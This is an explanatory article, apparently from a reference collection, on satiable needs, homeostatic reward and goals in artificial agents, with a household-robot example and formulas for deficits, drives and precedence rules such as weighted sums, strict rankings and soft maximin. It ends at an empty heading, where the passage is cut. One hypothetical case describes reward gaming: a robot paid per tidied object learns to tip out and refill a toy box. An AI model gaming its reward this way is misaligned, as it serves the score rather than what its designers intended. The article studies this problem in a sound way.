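# Needs as Proto-Goals: Satiable Drives, Scalar Reward and Explicit Goals in Artificial Agents

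## What a need is, and how it differs from a reward and a goal

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a need is an internal quantity that an agent has to keep at a sufficient level, such as the charge in a robot's battery. When the level runs low, the agent acts to restore it. When the level is high enough, the need ranks lower and the agent turns to whatever else is running short. Roboticists took the idea from the study of animals, and working examples go back at least to the late 1990s. Most learning agents instead try to maximise a number or achieve an explicitly described result.

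Needs are satiable, meaning that an agent can satisfy them completely at some finite level and gains nothing from more. This matters for AI safety because it suggests that an agent driven by needs would have less reason to hoard resources than one that maximises a total without limit. Whether this is true depends a good deal on how the designer represents the needs and on what else the agent can do.

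### Agents, rewards, goals and plans

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot or a program that books flights. Its state is its situation at one moment, including facts about itself, such as its battery charge. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error.

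What the agent improves towards is a scalar reward, a single number that it receives at each step. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, set out the standard formulation. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which is the sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, a number above 0 and at most 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. With γ at 0.99 it adds about 0.90, so the agent has more reason to work for later rewards.

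The formulation does not specify where the reward comes from. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in standard theory the designer decides this in advance. This works for a board game, where winning is the obvious thing to reward, but less well for an animal or a machine that has to look after itself.

A goal is an explicit description of a state of affairs to bring about, such as "the red mug is in the cupboard". *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) defines the word similarly. A plan is a sequence of actions the agent expects to lead from the present state to the goal, such as finding the mug, picking it up, opening the cupboard and putting the mug inside. Once the mug is in the cupboard, the agent is done with the goal and can drop the plan.

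### A household robot with three needs

*A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011) builds its framework on a scenario with a futuristic household robot. Suppose such a robot has three needs: battery charge, a tidy room and an up-to-date map of the flat. It keeps a number between 0 and 1 for each need, and its current numbers are as follows.

| Need | What the robot measures | Need level | Set point | Deficit |
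|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | Charge as a share of capacity | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Tidy room | Share of objects in their proper places | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Up-to-date map | Share of the floor scanned in the last day | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |

The need level is how fully a need is met at a given moment. The set point is the level, or band of levels, at which the need counts as satisfied, and the deficit is how far the need level falls short of it. For the robot, the need level is its own estimate of how tidy the room is, which can be wrong if, for example, it has missed a sock under the sofa.

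The drive is one number computed from all the deficits, and it is zero when every need is satisfied. A simple version, which Moerland and colleagues give as the usual one, multiplies each deficit by a weight for the importance of that need and adds up the results:

D = θ₁d₁ + θ₂d₂ + θ₃d₃

where d₁ to d₃ are the deficits and θ₁ to θ₃ (theta) the weights. If all the weights are 1, the robot's drive is 0.50 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.70. If the designer considers the battery twice as important as the rest, it is 1.20. In the version that Moerland and colleagues describe, each term is the absolute difference between the level and the set point, so that a surplus counts as well as a shortfall. That makes sense for blood sugar, where too much does harm, but it would penalise this robot for having a map slightly fresher than necessary.

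The literature uses the word "need" in different ways. Yoshida and colleagues, following older psychology, use it for the deviation from the set point. *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots* (Romero, Bellas and colleagues, 2020) defines a need as the internal state that the robot tries to reach or maintain, and each need has its own drive. The components are the same in every case. It is simplest to use "need" for the quantity, "deficit" for its gap from the set point and "drive" for the overall number.

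### The same robot with a reward, and with a list of goals

Now suppose the designer instead gives the robot a scalar reward of +1 for each object it puts away and −10 whenever its battery goes flat. With enough training, the robot will probably learn to visit its charger in time, because each flat battery loses it 10 points. But it earns the same +1 for putting a toy in the box whether the room is a mess or nearly spotless, and its total can always grow. A robot that discovers how to tip out the toy box and refill it will score very well. The designer can change the reward to prevent this, but will then have to look for other loopholes.

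With goals, the owner gives the robot a list in the morning: charge the battery to 80%, put every toy in the box, rescan the hallway. The robot plans each task, carries it out and crosses it off. By noon the list is empty. If the children then tip out the toy box, the robot does nothing until somebody gives it a new goal.

Given the numbers in the table, the robot with needs would probably go to the charger first, since the battery has the largest deficit, and start on the toys as the battery filled. Once all three needs are at their set points, the drive is zero and no need prompts the robot to act. When the battery drains or the children come home, a deficit opens up again and the robot goes back to work without being told to.

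A reward is a rating of the step the agent has just taken, a goal is a description of something to bring about, and a need is a measure of what is lacking and how badly. In *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, Kolonin and Krykov (2026) distinguish goals from needs by whether they end. A goal is finite and is complete when the agent achieves it, whereas a need requires ongoing satisfaction. They calculate the motivation to meet a need by multiplying its long-term priority by its current dissatisfaction. If the battery has priority 2 and the room priority 1, the robot in the table has a motivation of 1.0 to charge and 0.2 to tidy. Its motivation to update the map is zero, whatever the map's priority, because that need is currently satisfied.

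This is a definition, and Kolonin and Krykov's experiment does not test it. Their agent had four "needs" and learned to play ping-pong against a wall. Two of the needs were the positive and negative feedback for hits and misses. The paper states no level at which either of these two would be satisfied, so it is hard to tell them apart from ordinary reward.

The distinction between goals and needs is also not clean, because some goals persist as needs do. A maintenance goal explicitly describes a condition to be kept true over time, such as "the battery stays above 20%". In this plain form, the condition is either true or false, so at 21% nothing shows that it is close to failing. A need level, by contrast, falls gradually, and the agent can weigh a small deficit in one need against a large deficit in another.

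Needs and goals can both be expressed as rewards. Moerland and colleagues note that a designer can do this for a goal by rewarding the agent only when it reaches the goal state. For needs, the homeostatic reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next. Needs, rewards and goals therefore differ in how the agent represents what it is after, and someone who claims that needs produce different or safer behaviour has to show what the representation changes.

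### Needs as proto-goals

A need gives the agent a reason to act without specifying a result. The robot's battery deficit of 0.50 does not specify the charger in the hall, or any other place. A need is therefore a proto-goal, something from which the agent makes goals. The term "proto-goal" has no single recognised author in this sense, and the people who developed the idea used other names for it.

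Luck and d'Inverno called the raw material a "motivation", and their example is greed. Greed specifies no state of affairs to achieve, but it may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. The greed provides the reason and the goal specifies what to do. (Greed has no obvious level at which it is satisfied, so it is not a need in the strict sense, but the same relation holds for battery charge.)

Romero and colleagues turn this relation into a design method. The designer of an autonomous robot often does not know where the robot will end up, and so cannot specify its goals in advance, but does know how the robot works inside. They therefore separate the space of the robot's internal variables, where the designer defines needs, from the space of situations possible in a particular environment, where the robot searches for goals. They define a goal as a situation that lowers a drive when the robot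 reaches it. The same need for energy might make contact with a docking station the goal in one flat and plugging into a wall socket the goal in another, and these may require quite different skills.

A more recent framework, *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024), adds the people whom the robot is supposed to serve. A purpose is what a designer or user wants, and a desire is the robot's internal representation of it. A desire is called a need if the designer built it in and a mission if the robot learned it from a user. The paper's examples include a sufficiently charged battery, which is a homeostatic need, and a collection of fruit images for training a classifier, which is an epistemic need, one that concerns knowledge. The household robot's map would also be epistemic. Its tidy room would be a need if the designer built in that desire and a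 mission if the owner taught it later, although the quantity could behave identically in both cases. The distinction matters mostly for alignment, since a robot can misunderstand what its owner meant by tidy.

There is some support from biology for separating needs from goals. *Drives, Values, and Goals as Domain Translations of Behavioral Control* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that in mammals, compact circuits in the hypothalamus convert bodily states into motivation, while circuits spread across the prefrontal cortex produce plans.

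"Proto-goal" also has another meaning in reinforcement learning. *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (Bagaria, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem that an agent exploring a large world has far too many things it could try to achieve. In that paper, a proto-goal is a yes-or-no test of whether an event happened on a single step. In NetHack, a dungeon game with a lot of text, a simple set contains one such test for every word that might appear in the game's messages. Most of these are useless as goals, so an evaluator removes events that the agent has never observed, cannot reach or cannot control. It tests for control by comparing a policy that seeks the event with one that avoids it. If both encounter the event about equally often, as they would with sunny weather, the agent's behaviour makes no difference to it. The evaluator then favours the remaining events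 that are rare in the agent's experience or that tend to come with reward.

A proto-goal, as Bagaria and colleagues use the term, lacks only a time horizon to be a goal. Unlike a need, it has no level or deficit. Their agent has too many proto-goals, whereas the household robot has only three needs and must find out what would satisfy them.

### Origins in physiology, psychology and cybernetics

The oldest part of the idea is homeostasis, the term the American physiologist Walter Cannon introduced in the 1920s for how bodies keep their internal conditions steady. *From Claude Bernard to Walter Cannon. Emergence of the concept of homeostasis* (2008) traces the concept to the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard, who wrote about how the body actively stabilises itself against outside disturbances. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull made it part of a theory of learning called drive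 reduction theory. In this theory, a departure from the body's optimal state creates a drive, and animals learn largely because some of their actions reduce it. For example, a hungry rat learns to press a lever that gives it food. Homeostatic reward is more or less this theory in mathematical form.

Set points owe more to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, argue that the textbook picture of homeostasis, a thermostat correcting deviations from a fixed value, comes from the cyberneticists, and that Cannon had something broader in mind. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed in 1943 that all purposeful behaviour requires such negative feedback. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist in the same movement, described organisms as systems that must keep certain "essential variables"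 within limits, in effect a set point that is a range. Some physiologists have since objected to the thermostat picture because, as Bechtel and Bich recount, they have found no component in the brain that holds a set point for body temperature. This objection doesn't apply to a robot, whose designer can write the set point into the program. Others object that set points move. During an infection, for example, the body defends a higher temperature than usual. A designer may well want to copy this, for instance by having the robot raise the set point for its battery before a power cut.

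## Representing a need that can be completely satisfied

A designer who writes a set point into a robot's program has not yet made the need satiable. That depends on what the agent gains at every level, including levels far beyond the set point. Let v(x) be the value to the agent of having x units of something, such as litres of water or hours of charge. The need is satiable if there is a finite amount x* such that

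v(x) ≤ v(x*) for every amount x, however large.

Once the agent has x*, another unit either does not help it or makes it worse off. Because the definition depends on what the agent would gain from more, a robot with a broken charger still has a satiable need for charge, even though it cannot satisfy that need.

### Diminishing returns and bounded value

Diminishing returns mean that each further unit is worth less than the one before, while bounded value means that the total never exceeds some ceiling. Every satiable need has bounded value, because its value never exceeds v(x*), but a need with bounded value may not be satiable. For example, if v(x) = 1 − 1/(1+x), one unit is worth 0.5, nine units are worth 0.9 and 99 units are worth 0.99. The value never reaches 1, but each extra unit increases it, so more is always better.

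A satiable need also does not have to show diminishing returns before it is satisfied. If a robot needs three planks to bridge a gap, the first two are useless on their own, the third is worth a great deal and the fourth is worth nothing.

The table gives the value of each of five successive units when three are enough, under five different value functions.

| Value function | 1st unit | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Satiable? |
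|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logarithmic: ln(1+x) | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.18 | No |
| Bounded: 1 − 1/(1+x) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | No |
| Capped at three: min(x, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Squared: −(3−x)² | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | Yes |

An agent with the linear function takes the fourth unit and would give up as much for it as for the first. With the logarithmic function, it also takes the unit, but would give up only about a third as much as for the first. With the bounded function, it takes the unit if it has to give up less than 0.05 for it. With the capped function, it is indifferent, so it won't fetch the unit if that takes any effort, but has no reason to refuse it if someone delivers it. With the squared function, it turns the unit down and would make some effort to get rid of it if someone delivered it anyway.

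These differences can be hard to see when each unit takes a lot of effort. If the effort per unit is 0.25, an agent with the logarithmic function takes three units and stops, just like an agent with the capped function. If the effort falls to 0.01, the capped agent still takes three, but the logarithmic agent takes 99. So an agent that stops does not necessarily have a satiable need, because it may have stopped when another unit required too much effort.

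### Satisficing and discounting

Satisficing is the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. It is a rule for ending a search and doesn't specify what the agent values. In *The self regulation problem as an inexact steepest descent method*, Bento, Da Cruz Neto and colleagues (2012) apply a version of it to a person with many unsatisfied needs. At each step, the aspiration level is the value of the best available improvement after subtracting the cost of looking for it. The person accepts any change that achieves a fixed fraction of that level, then starts again from the new situation. For example, if the aspiration level is 10 and the fraction is 0.7, a change worth 7 is enough.

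Such a person settles for less than the best at every step but may still go on improving things indefinitely. A robot with a satiable need for charge, on the other hand, might compare every socket in the building to find the fastest, then plug itself in and stop charging at exactly 0.80. An agent can therefore satisfice without having satiable needs, and vice versa.

Discounting makes an agent prefer earlier rewards, but it does not give the agent a point at which it has enough. If an agent receives at most 1 per step and its discount factor is 0.99, its return can never exceed 100, but at every step it still prefers a larger reward to a smaller one.

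### Counting a shortfall only, or a surplus as well

The two satiable rows of the table correspond to two ways of calculating a deficit. A one-sided deficit is max(0, set point − level), so it is zero whenever the level is at or above the set point. Bento and colleagues treat needs this way, as gaps between aspiration and satisfaction that can't be negative. A two-sided deficit is |set point − level|, which also grows as the level rises above the set point.

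*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) uses the two-sided version to model how animals eat and drink. It simulates an experiment in which thirsty animals worked for water. One agent received all of its water by mouth, and another received half by mouth and half through a tube into the stomach. The second agent could sense only the water it drank, so each response seemed to bring it half as much, and it responded more slowly. Both agents took the same total amount and stopped at the set point, because taking more would have overshot it and counted as a punishment. The animals in the original experiment also stopped according to the total amount of water, whatever the route. With a one-sided deficit, the simulated agents would have had no reason to drink past the set point, but only the effort of responding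 would have given them a reason to stop.

A two-sided deficit can produce odd behaviour where a surplus does no harm. If the household robot has a set point of 0.90 for tidiness and finds every object in its place, the deficit gives it a reason to drop a sock on the floor. A one-sided deficit avoids this, though some researchers favour penalising excess for safety, because the penalty gives an agent an active reason to hold back.

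### A point or a band

When the set point is a band, the deficit is zero anywhere inside it, and outside it is the distance to the nearer edge.

The width of the band matters most for two-sided needs. The need to keep a greenhouse at exactly 21°C is satiable by the definition, but a robot would almost never satisfy it, because the temperature always drifts by a fraction of a degree. If anything from 19°C to 23°C is acceptable, the robot can leave the heating alone for hours.

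For a one-sided need, it helps to add a second threshold, so that the agent starts acting on the need at one level and stops at another. If the household robot left its charger at 0.80 and returned whenever the level fell below 0.80, it would be back within a minute. The designer can instead have it go to the charger when the level falls to 0.40 and stay there until it reaches 0.80, much as a thermostat switches the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. The robot then has to remember whether it is charging or working, because at a level of 0.60 it should continue with whichever it is doing.

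### How steeply urgency rises

With a linear drive, reducing a deficit by 0.1 produces the same reward whether the need is nearly full or nearly empty. Keramati and Gutkin instead raise the deficit, d, to a power greater than 1. For a single need, their drive is d^(n/m), where n and m are parameters and n is larger than m. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is d².

The household robot's battery has a deficit of 0.50, and the room has a deficit of 0.20. Under d², reducing the battery's deficit to 0.40 lowers the drive by 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, while reducing the room's to 0.10 lowers it by 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. The same reduction in deficit lowers the drive three times as much for the battery, although the designer has given the two needs equal weights. Similarly, Keramati and Gutkin note that hungrier rats persist longer before giving up when the number of lever presses required for each reward keeps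 increasing.

A steep drive also makes an agent averse to risk. Suppose a need has a deficit of 0.2 and the agent can choose between a guaranteed relief of 0.1 and an even chance of 0.2 or nothing. With a linear drive, the two options are equally good. With d², the guaranteed option leaves a drive of 0.01, whereas the gamble leaves 0 or 0.04, which averages 0.02. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent learned to prefer the steadier of two compartments that supplied the same energy on average.

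A squared drive has a small drawback near the set point. The last 0.01 of a deficit adds only 0.0001 to the drive, so an agent that gives any weight to effort will tend to stop slightly short.

The weights can also change with circumstances. *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (2006) represents a robot's goals as a set of drives whose priorities adapt during the robot's lifetime. Moerland and colleagues explain that in this approach the weight of a need can depend non-linearly on its current level and on a priority that the robot estimates as it operates, for instance by giving more weight to resources that are harder to obtain. A robot whose charger was far away could then learn to set off earlier. The need is still satiable, because its urgency is zero when the deficit is zero, however steeply it rises with the deficit.

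### Needs that come back

Some needs stay satisfied once they are met. A robot that has calibrated its camera, for example, may never have to do so again. But most of the needs that interest designers recur, and the model has to include this explicitly. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) criticises Keramati and Gutkin's theory for leaving it out. In that theory, the internal state stays fixed while the agent does nothing, so an agent that has reached its set point can remain there forever without acting.

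Moerland and colleagues give a simple rule for a level that runs down and recovers:

next level = level + ψ, if the agent consumes a resource that relieves the need

next level = level − ε, otherwise

Here ψ (psi) is the effect of the resource and ε (epsilon) is the decay per step. In practice the designer also keeps the level between 0 and 1. Suppose the household robot gains 0.05 of charge per minute on the charger and loses 0.01 per minute away from it. Charging from 0.30 to 0.80 takes 10 minutes, and the robot can then work for 50 minutes before its charge falls back to 0.30. It spends a sixth of its time charging, which is ε/(ε + ψ).

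The same calculation shows when an agent can't keep up. Suppose the robot tidies only as fast as the children make a mess, and scans the floor only as fast as the scans go out of date. Tidying and scanning would each take half its time, so with charging the shares add up to more than one. Although all three needs are satiable, the robot will never have all of them satisfied for long.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) stores the deficit instead of the level. Its agent lives in a small grid world of keys and doors and has three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each deficit starts at 0.5 and follows the rule

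next deficit = deficit + g − relief, kept between 0 and 1

where g is a constant rate of growth. Grasping or opening something gives a relief of 1, which clears the need at once. Exploring gives only 0.1 at a time, so a fully grown need takes at least ten rounds of it. The total drive is the sum of the squared deficits. Because the deficit can't go below zero, this is a one-sided design, and an agent that grasps something twice in quick succession gains next to nothing the second time.

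Decay can be more complicated than a constant loss. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, simulated an agent in a square arena with two hidden resources, with set points of 1 and 2. The agent's levels changed continuously, even while it was idle, and it suffered from muscle fatigue and lack of sleep. They report that the agent learned to regulate itself, although this was a single simulation in a very simple world. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) adds what it calls vulnerability, which means that a level is harder for the agent to restore when it is low. For example, a robot with a nearly flat battery may not have enough charge to reach its charger.

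Decay also means that satiability limits how much an agent benefits from having at one time, but not how much it consumes in total. The household robot gains nothing from a charge above 0.80, but it keeps using electricity for as long as it runs.

### Curiosity, company, money and a better world

Batteries are an easy case. With other motives, whether the need is satiable often depends on how the designer defines the quantity.

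Curiosity is satiable if it means wanting the answer to a particular question or wanting to keep a map up to date, although the second need returns as the map ages. The exploration need in *Satisfied, Not Solving* works much like the second. But many curious agents instead receive a bonus whenever they find something novel. Moerland and colleagues give the example of a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last visited a place. Each bonus is below 1, but the agent can collect another at every step. A robot could patrol the same ten rooms in a circle, receive 0.9 for each room and never have explored enough. Other agents are rewarded for improving their model of the world, and these bonuses stop once there is nothing left to learn. Such an agent still isn't satiated, because it would continue collecting bonuses if there were more to learn. Moerland and colleagues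 consider it unclear whether motives of this kind behave like homeostatic needs.

The evidence that a need can be satisfied is stronger for company, at least in mice. *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis* studied a strain that is especially sensitive to isolation. After a period alone, these mice interacted with others more than usual, much as an animal eats more after a fast. The study identified two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, one active during isolation and associated with social need, the other active during this rebound and associated with social satiety. The mice required touch to satisfy the need, so time in physical contact is a reasonable candidate for a satiable quantity that runs down. Popularity in the sense of having more friends than anyone else doesn't qualify, because no fixed number is enough when other people can make more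 friends too.

A need for money can be satiable if a person sets a target amount. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, discuss theories in which animals track the difference between their current and desired internal states, and Yoshida and colleagues credit them with suggesting that people's financial goals work as set points in the same way. Someone who wants 10,000 in savings and has no use for more has a satiable need, but the need isn't satiable if they raise the target by a tenth every time they reach it, even though a finite amount is enough at any given moment. The definition therefore requires the set point to stay fixed, or at least not to rise without limit.

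The need for money is harder to represent as satiable when money is a means of meeting other needs. If an agent has to cover costs of 1,000 a month for exactly a year, 12,000 is enough. But suppose the future is uncertain and each extra month of reserves halves the chance of ever running out. If never running out is worth 1 to the agent, reserves of x months are worth 1 − 1/2^x. This value is bounded, but the need is not satiable, because even a hundredth month of reserves adds a tiny amount. Satiable needs can therefore create an insatiable demand for the means of meeting them. In practice, how much the agent accumulates will depend on how easily it can do so.

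The wish to make the world better can be read in at least three ways. If it means making total welfare as high as possible, it is not satiable, because any gain is an improvement. If it means that everyone should have enough, it is satiable in principle. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* provides a small-scale example. In one condition, its agent can observe its partner's internal state as well as its own. If a designer counts the partner's deficits as part of the agent's own drive, the agent has a reason to help only until the partner reaches its set points. With several billion partners whose needs keep coming back, though, the total deficit would probably never reach zero, so in practice the agent would always have more to do. The easiest reading to satisfy is that the agent should do its share, such as giving away a tenth of its income, which it can do in full every year however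 much remains wrong with the world.

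## Deciding which need comes first

A robot can usually serve only one need at a time, so it requires a precedence rule to decide which need to serve first. The standard answer in economics is a utility function, which assigns a single value to every combination of charge, tidiness and map, and so fixes how much tidiness is worth a given amount of charge. In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Herbert Simon argued that an animal with several satiable needs can survive without a utility function.

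### Simon's argument

Simon began with an imaginary animal that needs only food. It wanders along branching paths, can see a few moves ahead and can store enough food to last for a certain number of moves. If it is hungry and sees food, it goes there. Otherwise it explores at random or rests. The chance that it starves before its next meal is roughly

(1 − p)^((H − v) × d^v)

where p is the share of points that hold food, d is the number of paths leading on from each point, v is the number of moves ahead that the animal can see, and H is the number of moves it can make without eating. Each move brings about d^v new points into view, and the animal has to spot food within H − v moves to reach it in time.

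Suppose that one point in 10,000 holds food, ten paths lead on from each point and the animal can go 100 moves without eating. Its chance of starving is about 0.00006 if it sees three moves ahead and about 0.38 if it sees only two. Its survival therefore depends mostly on its eyesight, storage capacity and food supply, and very little on how cleverly it chooses.

If the animal also needs water, it can look for both food and water as it explores. When only one store is low, it refills that one. When both are low, it has to choose, but a crude method will do, such as first refilling whichever store would run out sooner. This only requires comparing two lengths of time, so the animal never has to work out how much water a mouthful of food is worth.

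The argument assumes that the needs are satiable, since an animal that always wanted more food would never be free to look for water. It also assumes that the stores last from one find to the next, and that the animal has time to spare after serving every need. Finally, serving one need must not do much damage to another, as drinking would if a lion lived beside the water hole. The assumption about spare time fails for the household robot if charging, tidying and scanning together take more than the whole day. The designer then has to decide what to leave undone.

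Simon's conclusion is also only about survival. An animal that always finds enough may still walk much further than it has to.

### Largest deficit first, and weighted sums

The simplest rule is to serve the need with the largest deficit. Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, reject this rule for their simulated agents because it treats all needs as equally important. Food should come before socialising, so they multiply each deficit by a weight. The rule also ignores how fast a level is falling and whether the agent can do anything about it. A robot whose largest deficit is battery charge would wait beside a broken charger instead of cleaning the room.

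Some designers avoid comparing deficits. Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, describe a social robot that moved from one drive to the next in an order its designers had fixed. A fixed order gives every need a turn, but the robot can't respond to a sudden shortage.

Under a weighted sum, the agent chooses the action that most reduces the overall drive, so it takes every need into account at once. But satisfying one need can then make up for neglecting another. Suppose two animals have set points of 1 for both food and water. The first has a food level of 0.1 and a water level of 0.9, so its linear drive is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The second has levels of 0.5 and 0.5, so its drive is also 1, although the first animal is close to starving. Strannegård, Svangård and colleagues (2018) raise this objection in *Learning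 and Decision-making in Artificial Animals*, arguing that no amount of water can compensate for a lack of energy.

Squaring the deficits helps, because the drive is then 0.82 for the starving animal and 0.50 for the other. But enough small needs can still outweigh a large one. If an agent has a food deficit of 0.9, reducing it to 0.8 lowers the squared drive by 0.17. If it also has ten minor needs with deficits of 0.2, an action that clears all ten lowers the drive by 0.40. The agent will address the minor needs first, even if it is about to starve.

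### Strict rankings

A strict ranking prevents this. The agent serves its highest-ranked unsatisfied need and moves down the list only when that need is fully satisfied. The usual inspiration is the hierarchy of human needs that the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943, which puts physiological needs first, followed by safety, love, esteem and self-actualisation (realising one's potential).

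Satiability matters more for this rule than for any other. The agent turns to the second need on the list only when the first is satisfied, so it never gets there if the first is insatiable. Even a satiable need can take up most of the agent's time if it keeps coming back. If the overloaded household robot ranks charging, tidying and scanning in that order, the first two take up two-thirds of its time. Scanning requires half but gets only the remaining third, so the map is always out of date, and a fourth need would get no time at all.

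A strict ranking also lets trivial deficits override serious ones. A battery at 0.79 with a set point of 0.80 takes precedence over a room in complete chaos. A band of acceptable levels makes this less common, and Maslow himself did not hold the strict version. He thought that most people are partly satisfied in all their needs at once, and suggested that a typical person might be 85% satisfied in physiological needs and 10% in self-actualisation. (Whether a single reward can express a strict ranking is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

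A compromise is to rank only some of the needs. In their student thesis, *A Generic Model of Motivation in Artificial Animals Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Kleve and Ferrari (2022) give vital needs priority over the rest. They calculate an artificial animal's happiness by passing each need through its own utility function and combining the results. They report that earlier homeostatic rewards, which could not regulate the importance of different needs, failed in environments where the animals eventually die. One of their two models did best in every environment they tried, and both did better than a reward only for staying alive. This is some evidence that the way a reward combines needs matters, though they changed both the priorities and the shape of each utility function.

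### Protecting the need that is worst off

Strannegård and colleagues take a different approach with their artificial animals, or "animats". They define an animat's vitality as its lowest need level, so an animat with water at 0.8 and energy at 0.6 has a vitality of 0.6. It dies if its vitality reaches zero. The animat chooses the action a with the largest value of

min over all needs i of (xᵢ + λqᵢ(a))

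where xᵢ is the present level of need i, qᵢ(a) is what the animat has learned to expect action a to do to that level from now on, and λ (lambda) is the weight on the future. It learns a separate set of estimates for each need, and gives less weight to estimates that have fluctuated a lot.

Suppose a sheep with energy at 0.8 and water at 0.6 is standing on grass, and λ is 1. It expects eating to add 0.10 to energy and take 0.001 from water, so the lower of the two results is 0.599. It expects walking towards the water to add 0.08 to water over time and take 0.01 from energy, so the lower result is 0.68. Because 0.68 is higher than 0.599, the sheep walks to the water. If it expected from past experience that the walk would drain most of its energy, it would stay and eat.

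In the simplest experiment, a sheep of this kind lived in a world of three blocks: grass, sand and water. It learned within about 20 steps to alternate between eating and drinking, and it survived, while a sheep that acted at random soon died. In the other experiments with a comparison, the rival animat acted at random, could not form new concepts or lacked a sensor. No rival used a different precedence rule. The experiments therefore show that an agent can survive by protecting its worst-off need, but not that this works better than using a weighted sum.

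The rule's main weakness is that it ignores every need except the lowest. If the household robot's battery is at 0.1 and the charger is broken, no action raises the minimum, so the rule gives the robot no reason to tidy the room or do anything else useful. The rule also requires the levels of different needs to be comparable, so rescaling them can change which need comes first. Strannegård and colleagues use this in a proposal for training animats. A trainer would control an extra need directly, for instance through praise, and could give it priority by rescaling the others. Scaling the others up would make them less likely to be the lowest, but it would also make a nearly empty battery look safer than it was.

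Taking the minimum across objectives causes further trouble when the agent judges each action by the change it would make and scores doing nothing as zero. Any action that harms any objective even slightly then loses to doing nothing. Suppose each action has a 10% chance of harming any given objective, independently of the rest. With two objectives, 81% of actions harm neither. With 20, only 12% are harmless, and with 50, about 0.5% are. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, call the result "decision paralysis". They suggest that the agent ask a human for help when the minimum rules out an action that a simple sum would have favoured and there is no other usable plan. Needs that run down make paralysis less likely, because doing nothing then does harm too.

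### Soft maximin

Smith and colleagues look for a rule somewhere between a sum and a minimum. They pass each objective's value through a curve that exaggerates losses, then add up the results. With the scaling factor set to 1, their preferred curve is

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

where x is how good or bad the action is for that objective. The table compares three options under the three rules.

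| Effect on two objectives | Sum | Minimum | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing: 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large gain, slight loss: +3 and −0.1 | 2.9 | −0.1 | 1.28 |
| Large gain, large loss: +3 and −3 | 0 | −3 | −17.70 |

An agent that scores options by their minimum rejects the second option because of the slight loss. With soft maximin, the agent accepts the second option but firmly rejects the third, even though the third is no worse than doing nothing when scored by a sum.

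An objective on this curve is not satiable, because the logarithm keeps rising. With satiable needs, x would be minus the deficit and only the lower part of the curve would apply. How strongly the rule favours the worst need then depends on the scale of the deficits. If a deficit runs from 0 to 1, reducing it from 1 to 0.9 counts about 2.5 times as much as reducing it from 0.1 to 0, so the rule is close to an ordinary sum. If the designer first multiplies every deficit by 10, the ratio is about 8,100 and the agent attends to little besides its worst need.

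Smith and colleagues tested four such curves in four small grid worlds, against an existing method that first brings one objective up to a threshold and then maximises the other. In one world, the agent carried bottles along a corridor and sometimes dropped and broke one. It received a reward for deliveries and a separate penalty for breakages. On a combined score averaged over training, the preferred curve scored 5.57 and the threshold method 2.55. When they multiplied the delivery reward by 100, the scores were 5.38 and 2.04. When they multiplied the penalty by 100 instead, the preferred curve fell to −4.33 and the threshold method to −0.21.

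No method was clearly best across all four worlds. After 5,000 episodes of training, the preferred curve and the threshold method performed almost equally well. The main advantage of the preferred curve was that agents using it made fewer mistakes while learning. Each agent had only two objectives, so the experiments do not test whether soft maximin prevents paralysis when there are dozens.

### Priorities that adapt to scarcity

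All of these rules can go wrong if the agent operates in a different environment from the one its weights suit. Suppose the household robot loses 0.01 of charge per minute and sets off for its charger at 0.20. This is ample when the charger is five minutes away, but if it is 30 minutes away, the robot runs out of charge ten minutes short. *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, by George Konidaris and Andrew Barto, proposes one solution, which is to make the priorities adaptive. Its framework also keeps the levels of different drives comparable, so that one need does not dominate merely because of its units.

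The robot has to discover that a resource is scarce before it can give that resource more weight, and running out of battery power even once may leave it unable to recover. Giving more and more weight to a need that the robot can't satisfy at all only wastes time. A need's difficulty is a reason to start on it early only if an early start improves the chance of success.

### The PSI rule

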